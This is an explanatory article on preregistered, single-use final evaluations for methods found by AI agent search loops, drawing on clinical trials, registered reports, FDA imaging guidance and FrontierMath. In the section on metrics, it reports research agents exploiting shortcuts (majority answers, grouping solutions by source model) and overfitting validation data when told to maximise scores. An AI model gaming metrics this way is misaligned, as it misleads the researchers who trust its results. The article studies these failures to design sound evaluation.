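# Preregistered single-use final evaluation for methods discovered by AI agents

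## How a one-time final evaluation works

A one-time final evaluation judges a method found through a long search. The people who ran the search fix the method and the analysis plan, and then someone scores the method once on data that played no part in the search. The procedure is modelled on clinical trials and on registered reports, which are papers whose question and design a journal reviews and accepts before the results exist. AI research particularly needs it because AI agents (language models that write and run code on their own) can now propose and score hundreds of methods in a few days. The best score out of hundreds is partly due to luck and partly due to the agent fitting its method to the test.

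### The search loop and its data

Autoresearch, an open-source system by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a compact example of such a search. It uses a coding agent to improve the training code of a small language model. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in one run the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that made training faster. The agent could edit one file, had one metric to improve, and had a fixed time for each experiment.

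*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) presents the same loop as an algorithm. The agent reads the log of earlier attempts and proposes a new version of a script. An evaluator that the agent may not edit runs the script and returns a score. The new version stays if its score beats the best so far; otherwise the agent goes back to the previous best. Every attempt goes into the log, including crashes, and the loop repeats until the budget runs out. The result, whether a training recipe, an algorithm or a decision rule, is an agent-found method.

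The data in such a project have separate roles. Search data are any data whose scores the agent sees, directly or indirectly, while it looks for a method. An operator who looks at a score and then suggests a new direction, for example, has indirectly given the agent information about that score. A validation set is used to choose between candidates, and a final test set is used only to judge a method that has already been chosen.

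Whether a dataset is a validation set or a test set depends on how it is used, not on what it is called. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes agents that developed training methods against faults such as deception. The agents never saw the held-out benchmark, but the researchers used it to pick the highest-scoring of the leading methods for further trials. The paper therefore describes the benchmark as a validation set for that choice. The test was Petri, a separate behavioural audit that nobody had used to select anything.

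Test data are sequestered when the people and agents developing the method can neither read nor query them. Queries must be blocked because an agent that can submit predictions and get a score back learns something about the hidden items from the score. The holder is the person or body that controls access to the final test set.

### The protocol

1. End the search. The agent stops when its budget runs out or a stopping rule applies. *Scientist World*, a training ground for research agents, works this way: the agent develops against a visible slice of tests, and *Scientist World* (2026) has the hidden slice run on the final method only after the agent signals that it is done.

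2. Choose one candidate by a stated rule, for example the highest validation score among the methods that did not damage the model's general abilities. The rule may lean on the validation set as heavily as the team likes. It may not use the final test set at all.

3. Freeze the candidate. To freeze a method is to fix its code, settings and weights so that anyone can detect a later change, usually by recording a short digital fingerprint of the files. A training recipe needs more care than a finished model, because each training run gives a slightly different result. The freeze has to cover the number of runs and their random seeds, or the team could train five times and submit the luckiest.

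4. Register the analysis. A preregistration is a dated, unalterable record of the hypothesis, the analysis and the decision rule, which the team makes before anyone opens the test data. It names the metric, the baseline for comparison, the threshold for success and the treatment of failures, such as whether a crash or an unreadable answer counts as wrong. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, give a usable form for the threshold: take the difference between the method's mean score and the baseline's, compute the lower end of its confidence interval, and require that lower end to reach the smallest gain worth having. Their protocol also registers earlier than it strictly needs to, before the search begins, so that the record covers the agent's tools, budget and stopping rule too.

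5. The holder runs the evaluation once. The developers hand over the frozen method, and the holder checks the fingerprint and scores the method and the baseline on the same items.

6. Report whatever comes out. A team that can quietly drop a bad result has not committed to anything. Ning and colleagues close this gap by charging every audit that starts, including the ones that nobody finishes, against an error allowance set in advance. The registered analysis is confirmatory. Anything else that the team notices in the results is exploratory, and it can go into the report under that name.

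7. Retire the data. Single use is the rule that a final test set opens for one planned evaluation and then goes out of service. Once people have seen its results the set is spent: it can serve as search data for the next project, but it can no longer give an untouched verdict. Scoring a revised method on it would be adaptive reuse, meaning that earlier scores from the set had shaped the new candidate.

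Single use is the strictest version of the last step. Clinical trials allow several planned looks at the data under a scheme called alpha spending, and computer scientists have designed mechanisms that make some reuse of the data safe by limiting what each query reveals.

Researchers have tried this protocol, or parts of it, in a number of settings. These cases show who holds the final test data, how often anyone may use them, and how much the commitment slows research and uses up data. The last issue is more pressing for agents than for people, because a loop that runs hundreds of experiments in two days can produce finished candidates much faster than anyone can collect fresh test sets.

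### Three sources of false improvement

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a search can appear to make progress when it has made none: picking the best of several candidates, testing many times, and adapting new candidates to earlier scores.

Reporting the best of several scores inflates the result, because the winner of a noisy comparison has usually been lucky as well as good. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, isolated this effect in prompt search. Their shortlist of prompts came from a search on other items, so no candidate could have adapted to the evaluation pool. To imitate careless practice, they scored the whole shortlist on that pool and reported the top score. Across two subjects of an exam benchmark and two search tools, that score exceeded the reference figure by an average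 of 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points. The reference came from a softer selection rule that spreads its choice over the shortlist, so part of the gap is not luck.

Repeated testing lets some worthless changes pass by chance. A significance test with a 5% false-alarm rate will pass, on average, ten of 200 worthless changes.

Adapting candidates to earlier test scores is potentially the largest source of bias. When candidates are independent of the test items, the error in their scores grows only with the square root of log *k*, where *k* is the number of candidates. But Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) note in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that a simple adaptive strategy, similar to combining the models that happened to score well, can make the bias grow with the square root of *k*. For 200 candidates, that is about six times as large, ignoring constants.

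Results in practice have mostly been better than this worst case. The textbook rule is that a team uses the final test set only once, but machine learning researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years with surprisingly little overfitting, as Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) note in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. The exception came when they gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents couldn't access. How much an agent overfits therefore depends a good deal on its instructions and access, which outsiders can rarely inspect.

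Sun and colleagues measured the combined effect in a live loop. Over 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies forest cover, and the loop judged every change on one reused evaluation set. Under the worst of the acceptance rules they compared, 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no real gain on separate data. But under the simplest rule, which accepts the top scorer, the final program was truly 7.0 points better than the starting one, and the smaller of their two evaluation sets (2,000 examples) overstated the gain by only 0.4 points. A long search can therefore improve a program even when some of the changes credited with the improvement did not help.

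A fresh final test set by itself removes only the problem of adaptation. Sun and colleagues point out that selection and repeated testing mislead even when every round uses new data. A team that scored all its candidates on the fresh set and reported the best one would therefore gain little. The protocol prevents this selection by having the team submit only one candidate, so it can't use the final data to pick a winner. The holder also runs only one evaluation, which keeps the false-alarm rate at the level set in the plan.

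This protection covers only a single project. A laboratory that runs forty searches, each with its own clean final test at the 5% level, should expect two passes even if none of them found anything. A reader who hears about only those two can't tell that they passed by chance, so step 6 matters as much as the sealed data.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has produced 200 methods, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and the team scores each one on 1,000 items. For answers that are either right or wrong, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* items as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is 0.0145, or 1.45 percentage points.

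If the 200 methods make their errors independently, the highest of their scores will on average be about 2.75 standard errors, or 4 points, above the true accuracy, so the top-scoring method will appear to have an accuracy of 74%. The usual 95% interval, calculated as though that method had been the only one tested, runs from about 71.3% to 76.7% and excludes the true value of 70%.

Now the team freezes the winner, and the holder scores it on 1,000 fresh items. The expected score is 70%, because luck on the old items does not carry over to new ones. The measured score is an unbiased estimate, but it still has noise. Its 95% interval is plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.8 points.

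More items help in both places. With 10,000 search items, the winner's inflation would drop from 4 points to about 1.3, whereas cutting the number of candidates from 200 to ten would only lower it to 2.2. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) gives a small-scale example in which an agent was choosing training data for a model. The agent measured progress on 50 items from a test of instruction following, with a standard error of 7 points. It pursued an apparent gain over the baseline, 0.52 against 0.47, until it switched to all 541 items. The standard error was then 2.1 points, and the gain disappeared.

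The 4-point figure is an upper estimate because it assumes that the methods' errors are independent. Methods scored on the same items tend to fail on the same hard ones, so their scores vary together and the luckiest method leads the others by less. Mania and colleagues compared 66 image classifiers and found that an average pair was right or wrong together on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if errors were independent. If the 200 methods agreed that often, the winner's score would be inflated by about 2.4 points instead of 4. An agent that makes small edits to a single script probably produces methods that are more alike than that, and at 95% agreement the inflation would be 1.4 points.

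The same correlation makes the final test more precise if the holder compares the method with the baseline item by item. Miller recommends this paired comparison where practical, and so does *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025). In the example, an unpaired comparison of two methods on 1,000 items has a 95% interval of plus or minus 4.0 points. Pairing narrows it to plus or minus 2.4 points if the methods agree on 85% of items. With a registered minimum gain of 2 points, the frozen method would then have to beat the baseline by about 4.4 points to pass, so a final test of this size will miss many modest but real improvements.

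All of these figures hold only if the items are independent. When several questions are about the same passage, the effective number of items is smaller. On one reading benchmark, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The registered plan should specify how the analysis will group such questions.

### A metric that measures the wrong thing

A clean final test gives an unbiased estimate of whatever the metric measures, but that estimate is useless if the metric measures the wrong quantity.

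In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran into the problem with agents meant to find ways of training a strong model from a weaker model's labels. On a set of mathematics problems, the agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. On a set of programming problems, they worked out how to group the solutions by the language model that had written them, and which groups contained more correct ones. Both tricks raise the score without improving how the strong model is trained from the weaker model's labels. They would also raise it on a fresh final test set from the same source, because the new items would have the same regularities, so there would be no suspicious gap between the search score and the final score.

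The team should look for such shortcuts during the search, while it can still change the metric and inspect what the agent's methods do. After the final run, applying a corrected metric is a new analysis. The team can apply it to the old results as exploratory work, but for a confirmatory answer it needs a new registration and another unused test set.

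## Trial registration and registered reports as the models

Most steps of the one-time final evaluation come from medicine, where regulators and journal editors developed them to stop investigators from choosing a favorable analysis after seeing the results. Psychologists later added the registered report. Both fields have some evidence on whether these commitments work, and machine learning researchers have tried a few times to copy them.

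### How a drug trial commits itself

A confirmatory trial tests a hypothesis that the investigators stated in advance, such as whether a drug prevents more deaths than a placebo. The standard guide to the statistics is the European Medicines Agency's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), better known as ICH E9. ECRIN's *ICH Statistical Principles for clinical trials E9* outlines the guide's topics, which include the difference between confirmatory and exploratory trials, the choice of primary and secondary outcomes, and designs that allow several looks at the data.

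Under the *Clinical Trials* policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a medical journal should consider a trial for publication only if the investigators registered it publicly at or before the time the first patient consented to take part. The registration date is the day they first submitted the entry, even if the registry posted it weeks later.

The entry specifies a primary outcome, which is the one measurement that decides whether the trial succeeded, and when the investigators will take it. A heart trial might use deaths from any cause within 30 days. Every other measurement is secondary. Without this commitment, a useless drug has many chances to appear effective. Suppose a trial measures 20 independent outcomes and the drug affects none of them. Under the usual two-sided 5% test, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit, so the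 chance that at least one does is about 40%.

The statistical analysis plan is a longer and more technical document. It sets out exactly how to calculate the primary outcome, how to handle data from patients who drop out, and which subgroups the statisticians will examine. They finish it before unblinding, when they learn which patients received the drug. They may finish it years after the first patient enrolled, but the delay does little harm because nobody on the team can tell which analysis would favour the drug until unblinding.

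An independent data monitoring committee, whose members have no stake in the drug, has to watch the results during the trial in case the drug is killing people or works so well that withholding it would be wrong. The committee sees the results for each treatment group, but the company and the investigators normally hear only a recommendation to continue, change or stop. The holder of a final test set has a similar role, since they also see results that the developers must not see.

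### Repeated looks and alpha spending

Each look at the accumulating results gives a useless drug another chance to pass. If the investigators test at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end, and claim success if either test is significant, the false-positive rate is about 8%. With five evenly spaced looks, it is about 14%. Five tests on separate groups of patients would give 23%, but here each look includes all the patients from the earlier ones, so the results tend to agree.

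A group-sequential plan sets the number of looks in advance and divides the 5% among them. The table gives two common divisions for five looks. Each figure is the highest p-value at which the trial can stop and claim success. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the drug does nothing.

| Look | Share of the data | Equal thresholds (Pocock) | Strict early thresholds (O'Brien–Fleming) |
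|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.58% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 1.58% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 1.58% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 80% | 1.58% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 1.58% | 4.1% |

Under either plan, a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing at any of the five looks. Each column adds up to more than 5%, again because the looks overlap. Strict early thresholds are popular because they leave the final test nearly as easy to pass as it would be with no earlier looks. To keep a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial with strict early thresholds needs about 3% more patients than a trial with a single look, while a trial with equal thresholds needs about 21% more.

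Alpha spending is a more flexible version of the same idea, where alpha is the permitted false-positive rate. The investigators fix a function that gives the amount of alpha they may have used by the time any given fraction of the data has come in, but they don't have to fix the dates of the looks. If the function is a straight line, a look at 40% of the data may use 2 of the 5 percentage points, and a second look at 70% may use another 1.5. The timing of the looks must not depend on the results so far.

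Ordinary alpha spending assumes that the treatment stays the same throughout the trial, so that patients in the fifth look receive the same drug as patients in the first. It therefore does not correct for adaptive reuse.

### The two stages of a registered report

In the first stage of a registered report, the authors send a journal their introduction and methods before they collect or analyse the data. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the design could answer it, and can ask for changes while changes are still possible. If they are satisfied, the journal gives an in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the authors do what they proposed.

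The authors then run the study and submit the complete paper. In this second stage, the reviewers check that the authors followed the plan, that the conclusions fit the results, and that any unplanned analysis is labeled as such. They can't reject the paper for failing to find the effect.

A registered report commits the journal as well as the authors, so authors have less reason to hide a null result than under preregistration without review, which commits only them. Psychologists adopted the format partly to publish replications, which journals had tended to reject. Nosek and Lakens called for proposals as guest editors in 2013. *Registered Reports* introduced the resulting special issue, which contained 15 articles with replications of important results in social psychology.

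### Evidence that the commitments change results

The best-known figures from medicine come from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). Kaplan and Irvin recalculated the main results of 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%).

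The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. None of the earlier trials had registered before publishing, and all of the later ones had. Kaplan and Irvin also report that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant positive result on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. This suggests how registration could have caused the drop, since nearly half of those trials might have reported a success if the investigators had been free to pick their outcome afterwards.

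This is suggestive, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of registration. Every trial in one group is older than every trial in the other, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the difference equally well. Kaplan and Irvin rule out two possibilities fairly well. The later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since 64% of them used a placebo, against 60% of the earlier ones. Industry had not withdrawn either, since 23 of the 25 later trials had industry money or donated drugs. Other explanations remain possible. Routine heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design does not allow a causal conclusion.

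A change in the kind of outcome doesn't explain the decline either. Roughly half of the earlier trials and only four of the later ones had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which a drug can shift more easily than it can prevent deaths. But among the listed trials whose primary outcome was death or a clinical event such as a stroke, about 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

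Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry came before publication, which is much looser than the ICMJE's requirement to register by the time the first patient enrols. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, so most had probably enrolled patients before the registry existed. A late entry can still prevent investigators from switching outcomes if they file it before seeing the results. The figures are therefore better evidence about naming an outcome before publication than about registering before enrolment.

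*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% success rate would be suspicious even without a comparison. If every hypothesis in the field were true and every study had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, about 80% of first hypotheses would succeed. A rate of 96% almost requires that authors drop failures, adjust analyses or write the hypothesis after seeing the data.

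The size of the gap is harder to interpret because researchers choose whether to submit a registered report. They may choose it when they doubt the effect, as someone replicating a contested finding often does, and a lower success rate would then partly reflect the questions they asked. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, set out to build a database that pairs registered reports with closely matched standard papers. Matching helps with differences such as topic, but it can't capture an author's private expectations. Only random assignment deals with those, and Nosek (2022), in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, proposed a randomised trial of the format. The evidence that preregistration without prior review makes positive results rarer is more mixed.

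### When nobody checks the registration

Registration does little if authors can ignore it. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* defines primary outcome switching as adding, removing or changing a primary outcome, including its time frame or metric. A team that registers deaths at 90 days as its primary outcome but reports deaths at 30 days has switched, even though both are measures of mortality.

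In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) looked for outcome switching in every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that requires authors to report every prespecified outcome and declare any change. The team compared each of the 67 papers with its pre-trial protocol or, if there was none, its registry entry. The papers correctly reported 76% of the prespecified primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 undeclared new outcomes, more than five per trial.

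Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one discrepancy. That figure needs some care, because a missing secondary outcome was enough to count and the researchers did not try to judge motives. Thirteen trials (19%) left out a primary outcome. An earlier review of 27 studies of the same problem, which Goldacre and colleagues cite, found that a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of those studies also checked the direction of the changes, and in half of the trials the switch favoured a significant result.

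The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that its editors use their own judgement about which outcomes to report. The public record made it possible to detect the discrepancies, but this took between one and seven hours per trial, and nobody was obliged to act on them.

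Laboratories that use AI agents would face the same difficulty with far more plans to compare. Software can do part of the comparison when the plan is a program, and some research teams already enforce their preregistrations this way.

### Attempts in machine learning

Preregistration is still unusual in machine learning. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) found it rare in research on language processing and argued for its adoption. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposed a two-phase version for researchers who build predictive models. Before training anything, the researchers record the question, the outcome they will predict, how they will split the data, the metric and the baselines. They register again before opening the test set, which they then use once.

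The first phase is needed because a clean test set doesn't stop researchers from choosing a question that makes their results look good. Hofman and colleagues illustrate this with predictions of how widely a social media post will spread. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can be right almost 100% of the time, mainly because very few posts get that many, while a model that predicts the number of re-posts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both during development could choose to publish only the first without ever using the test data. Hofman and colleagues also had machine learning researchers try the template on an example problem, interviewed them, and concluded that several might have produced biased estimates without it.

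After a small trial in computer vision, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020, *The pre-registration experiment*) organised a larger experiment at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Their workshop accepted papers before there were any results, so reviewers could judge only the argument and the experimental design. They complained that reviewers reward the highest benchmark score, so negative results go unpublished and other groups waste time repeating them. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020) contains 23 papers with completed experiments.

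The organisers ran the workshop again the next year. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop* describes the first edition as a successful pilot and mentions requests for a repeat. The second edition's site, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, lists ten accepted proposals. Authors received decisions in October 2021 and had until early May 2022 to submit their results. dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021) lists three papers in the final proceedings.

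The other seven may have run out of time, published elsewhere or lost interest after a disappointing result. The workshop invited authors to submit the second paper but could not require it, which makes it a weaker remedy for missing negative results. Readers can at least see which experiments lack a reported outcome by checking the public list of proposals, and no such list exists for ordinary papers.

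The workshops also tested only half of what an agent-found method needs, because they reviewed proposals in advance but had no holder to keep test data from the authors. Authors could therefore have tried their idea on a public benchmark before writing the proposal. The second review was meant to confirm that they had made a good-faith attempt at the proposed experiments. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026) cites the two workshops but does the opposite, with no advance review and a test set that opens once.

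### A template for experiments on AI agents

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) is about behavioural experiments with agents as the subjects, in which a researcher might give a language model an economic game or a moral dilemma and record its choices. The agent does not invent anything, but the researcher is as tempted to try again as an operator running a search loop, because another attempt takes seconds and costs pennies.

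To show how much small choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards an irrelevant number. The experiment used every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the irrelevant number and the answer, three ways of presenting that number, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 versions of one study. On an index where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the number, to above 1, so a researcher could have picked versions to support almost any conclusion.

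The range probably exaggerates a researcher's freedom in practice, since a normal study would average over several questions rather than report just one. Vaccaro offers it as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether models show anchoring. Even so, the count does not include rewording the prompts, which is the easiest thing to change.

In the template, researchers record the exact version of each model, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings, the limits on computation and retries, and how they will handle refusals and unreadable answers. They also state which analyses are confirmatory and attest that they have not begun collecting the data. If they plan to check that a result holds across several models, they name all the models beforehand and report the results for every one. A staged option lets them change the design after a pilot if the plan already contains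 the rule for changing it. For example, the plan might say that if the model gets fewer than 20% of the pilot items right, the researchers will add a specified amount of context.

The field most relevant to agent-found methods is the history of pilot tests, where researchers must disclose how many prompts and which models they tried during development, and whether early results influenced the hypothesis. Vaccaro includes it to answer the objection that someone could explore widely and then register only the version that worked, but concedes that a dishonest researcher can still lie about the history. A search loop has the advantage that its log records this history without relying on anyone's memory.

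Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary, in reply to economists who object that it is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute. In medicine, the expense of a trial limits how many versions anyone can try, and Vaccaro sees preregistration as replacing that limit when experiments are cheap.

### What does not carry over

Vaccaro's reply is right about the need, but registration alone restrains an agent very little. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 worthless methods at the 5% level, and the team registers one of the roughly 50 that pass by chance. The registration has a complete analysis plan and a genuine date, but the team then runs the registered test on the same items. If the method is deterministic, it gives the same answers and passes again. On items that neither the agent nor the team has used, it would have a 5% chance of passing.

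Drug developers also explore before they register a confirmatory trial, and this is accepted practice. But an exploratory trial takes months or years, so a company can run only a few for each drug. More importantly, the confirmatory trial enrols new patients. Its data do not exist when the investigators register it, so earlier exploration cannot have fitted the drug to those patients. The registration date is enough to show that the plan came before the results.

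In medicine, a trial's registration date provides most of the proof that nobody had seen the data when the plan was written, because the data are collected later. Benchmark items already exist when the plan is written, so the date doesn't show who had seen them, and an attestation that data collection has not begun has no clear meaning. The proof has to come from a holder who kept the items sequestered.

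Unused test data also runs out. Hofman and colleagues describe a continuous stream of new data as the ideal, but note that researchers usually have one static dataset, which they divide into parts. A collection of 10,000 unused items provides only ten single-use tests of 1,000 items each. A medical researcher can usually recruit more patients, although this is slow and expensive. Forecasting is the area of machine learning closest to a trial in this respect, because each month produces new data that did not exist when the method was developed.

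Registrations have also become easy to produce. The two platforms that Hofman and colleagues describe, OSF and AsPredicted, let researchers keep a dated plan private until they choose to release it. That is reasonable for a person who files a few plans a year and worries about a rival taking the idea. But an agent could write 1,000 plans in an afternoon, and its operators could publish only those whose predictions came true. The ICMJE's rule prevents this in medicine by requiring trials to be registered publicly from the start. The equivalent for agent-found methods would be a public list of every plan, with an entry for each final test, whether or not it succeeded.

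## Who holds the test data in medical imaging and in FrontierMath

In American medical imaging, the regulator has set out how companies should keep test data away from their own developers, and a group of professional societies has built a separate store of test images. By contrast, the company that paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, could see most of the answers.

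### The FDA's terms for reusing test data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, such as possible tumours on a mammogram, for a doctor to check. Its guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers testing how well doctors perform with this software. Section V.B, "Test Data Reuse", deals with companies that want to test a new version on images they have used before.

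The FDA accepts that test images are hard to get, but warns that both the software and the doctors can become tuned to a set that a company uses repeatedly. If the company has only changed how the marks appear on the screen since the last test, the same images may be acceptable with new doctors who don't know the earlier results. If it has retrained the algorithm or built a new one, the FDA encourages it to collect new cases and discourages reuse.

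A company that still wants to reuse images should show that this does not introduce unreasonable bias. The FDA recommends that it:

- draw the test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time;
- retire images from outdated equipment or scanning protocols;
- set a small fixed limit on how many times it uses each case;
- keep a "firewall", so that only the regulatory assessment team can reach the images and everyone else sees only summary results;
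- log each use of the data, including who had access, the test conditions and the summary results;
- recruit new doctors for each study.

Random drawing greatly reduces the overlap between tests. If the database has 5,000 cases and each test draws 500, two tests will share about 50 cases. The FDA does not specify the limit on uses per case, so the company has to choose it.

The company should also keep an audit trail showing that training cases did not leak into the test set, that the company finalized the algorithm before testing it, and how much it has used the same cases to test other algorithms. The record of those other tests should include results the company never reported to the FDA, so a reviewer can see any failures that came before a success.

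Finally, the company should report results separately for the reused and new cases, since a better score on the reused cases suggests tuning. This check is weak when few cases are reused. With 50 reused cases, 450 new ones and an accuracy of about 80%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 6 points, so only a gap of about 12 points would be distinguishable from chance. But a gap of that size would raise the overall score by only 1.2 points, because the reused cases are a tenth of the total.

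The guidance is non-binding, so companies may take another approach that satisfies the law. However, a federal regulation makes some preregistration compulsory by requiring a detailed description of prespecified test methods and datasets for several kinds of image analyser. The FDA also recommends that companies send it their protocols for review before they start testing. This review resembles the first stage of a registered report, but without the promise of acceptance.

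More recent FDA documents cover AI devices more broadly. Lenz and Baumhardt (2025) summarise two of them in *FDA Would Like to Join You in the Sandbox* and report that companies should sequester their test data, keep them out of development and have a process to prevent unauthorised access. One of the two, now in its 2025 version as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, is about plans for future changes to a device's model, which the FDA can approve in advance. Such plans could make it more tempting to reuse test data, since each planned update needs a test. The other is a draft from early 2025 on the whole life of an AI device. Among other things, the FDA wants the device's labelling to include the prespecified performance criteria. The final version is on the B-list of the FDA's guidance agenda.

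Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, the company that wants to sell the device still holds the test data. The FDA compares the firewall around the assessment team to the one around a clinical trial's data monitoring committee, but that committee is independent, while the assessment team may work for the company.

### A sequestered store of medical images

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) offers a way for someone other than the company to hold the test data. *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness* (Whitney, Baughan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering funds MIDRC, the University of Chicago hosts it, and three professional societies in radiology and medical physics lead it. MIDRC began in 2020 with images from COVID-19 patients. By April 2023 its open collection covered more than 55,000 patients.

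MIDRC assigns about 80% of patients to an open commons, which developers can use for training, and about 20% to a sequestered commons. *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023) describes how MIDRC divides each new batch. It first identifies patients already in its collection and puts their new images in the same commons as their old ones. This prevents developers from training a model on one scan of a patient and then testing it on another.

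Software splits the remaining patients by stratified sampling. It groups those with the same hospital site, type of scan, COVID status, race, age group, sex and ethnicity, then randomly assigns about 80% of each group to the open commons and about 20% to the sequestered one.

An ordinary random split is balanced on average, but any particular split might, for example, put too many older patients in the test data. To compare random splitting with stratified sampling, Baughan and colleagues split a sample of 5,000 patients 2,000 times with each method. Stratified sampling gave a better balance for most groups but not for the rarest. The sample had only 17 American Indian or Alaska Native patients, and a fifth of 17 is three or four people, which is also far too few to measure how well an algorithm works for the group.

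The two collections are alike by design and contain patients from the same hospitals, so an algorithm that has learned the quirks of one hospital's scanners can use them on the sequestered images too. A good score is therefore weaker evidence of how the algorithm would perform at hospitals that contribute nothing to MIDRC.

The sequestered commons is mainly for developers who want to bring a product to market. MIDRC draws a test set that suits the developer's task and scores the algorithm without giving the developer direct access to the cases. MIDRC promotes this as a way to make validation easier for FDA submissions (MIDRC, 2023), and it has a working group on validation and regulation.

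The sampling procedure that Baughan and colleagues describe does not include a count of how often each case has been used. Without that count, readers of a result cannot know whether the cases were fresh or had already been used in many tests. MIDRC controls the data, so it could easily keep one. It also regularly adds data from new patients, which gives it the growing database that the FDA recommends.

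*MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* (Armato, Drukker and colleagues, 2025) describes how MIDRC tested algorithms in a public contest to rate the severity of COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The test images came from incoming cases that MIDRC had reserved for the contest, separately from those it sequesters for the FDA approval process. Contestants submitted their algorithms in Docker containers, which package everything a program needs to run, and the organisers ran them.

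In the validation phase, a leaderboard showed each algorithm's score on 197 images. In the ten-day test phase, each contestant could submit up to three algorithms for scoring on 814 other images, and nobody learned these scores until the contest ended. Anyone who had helped organise the contest, seen test data early or labelled test images could not compete.

These rules prevented contestants from adapting to the test scores but allowed some selection, because the ranking used each contestant's best algorithm. If a contestant submitted three equally good algorithms with independent errors, the best score would be 0.85 standard errors too high on average.

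Some public bodies are much less strict. The National Cancer Institute's *Validate and Test Your DICOM De-Identification Algorithms Using MIDI Benchmark* lets teams test software that removes personal details from medical images. Each team may submit once a day to a validation queue and once a day to a test queue. A team that submitted every day could collect 365 test scores in a year, which would make the test queue a second validation set.

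### What OpenAI could see in FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians had written hundreds of original problems for it, and Epoch kept nearly all of them private. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contributors signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to email the problems or put them in online editors. The post's author believed that most contributors expected only Epoch to run the benchmark.

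On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. Earlier models had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). A new version of the FrontierMath paper, released around the same time, acknowledged OpenAI's support. According to the complaint then posted on LessWrong, many contributors had not known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments. Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had access to much of the benchmark but had verbally agreed not to train on it, and that Epoch had a separate set that OpenAI had not seen.

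According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions for all but 50, for which it would get only the statements. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

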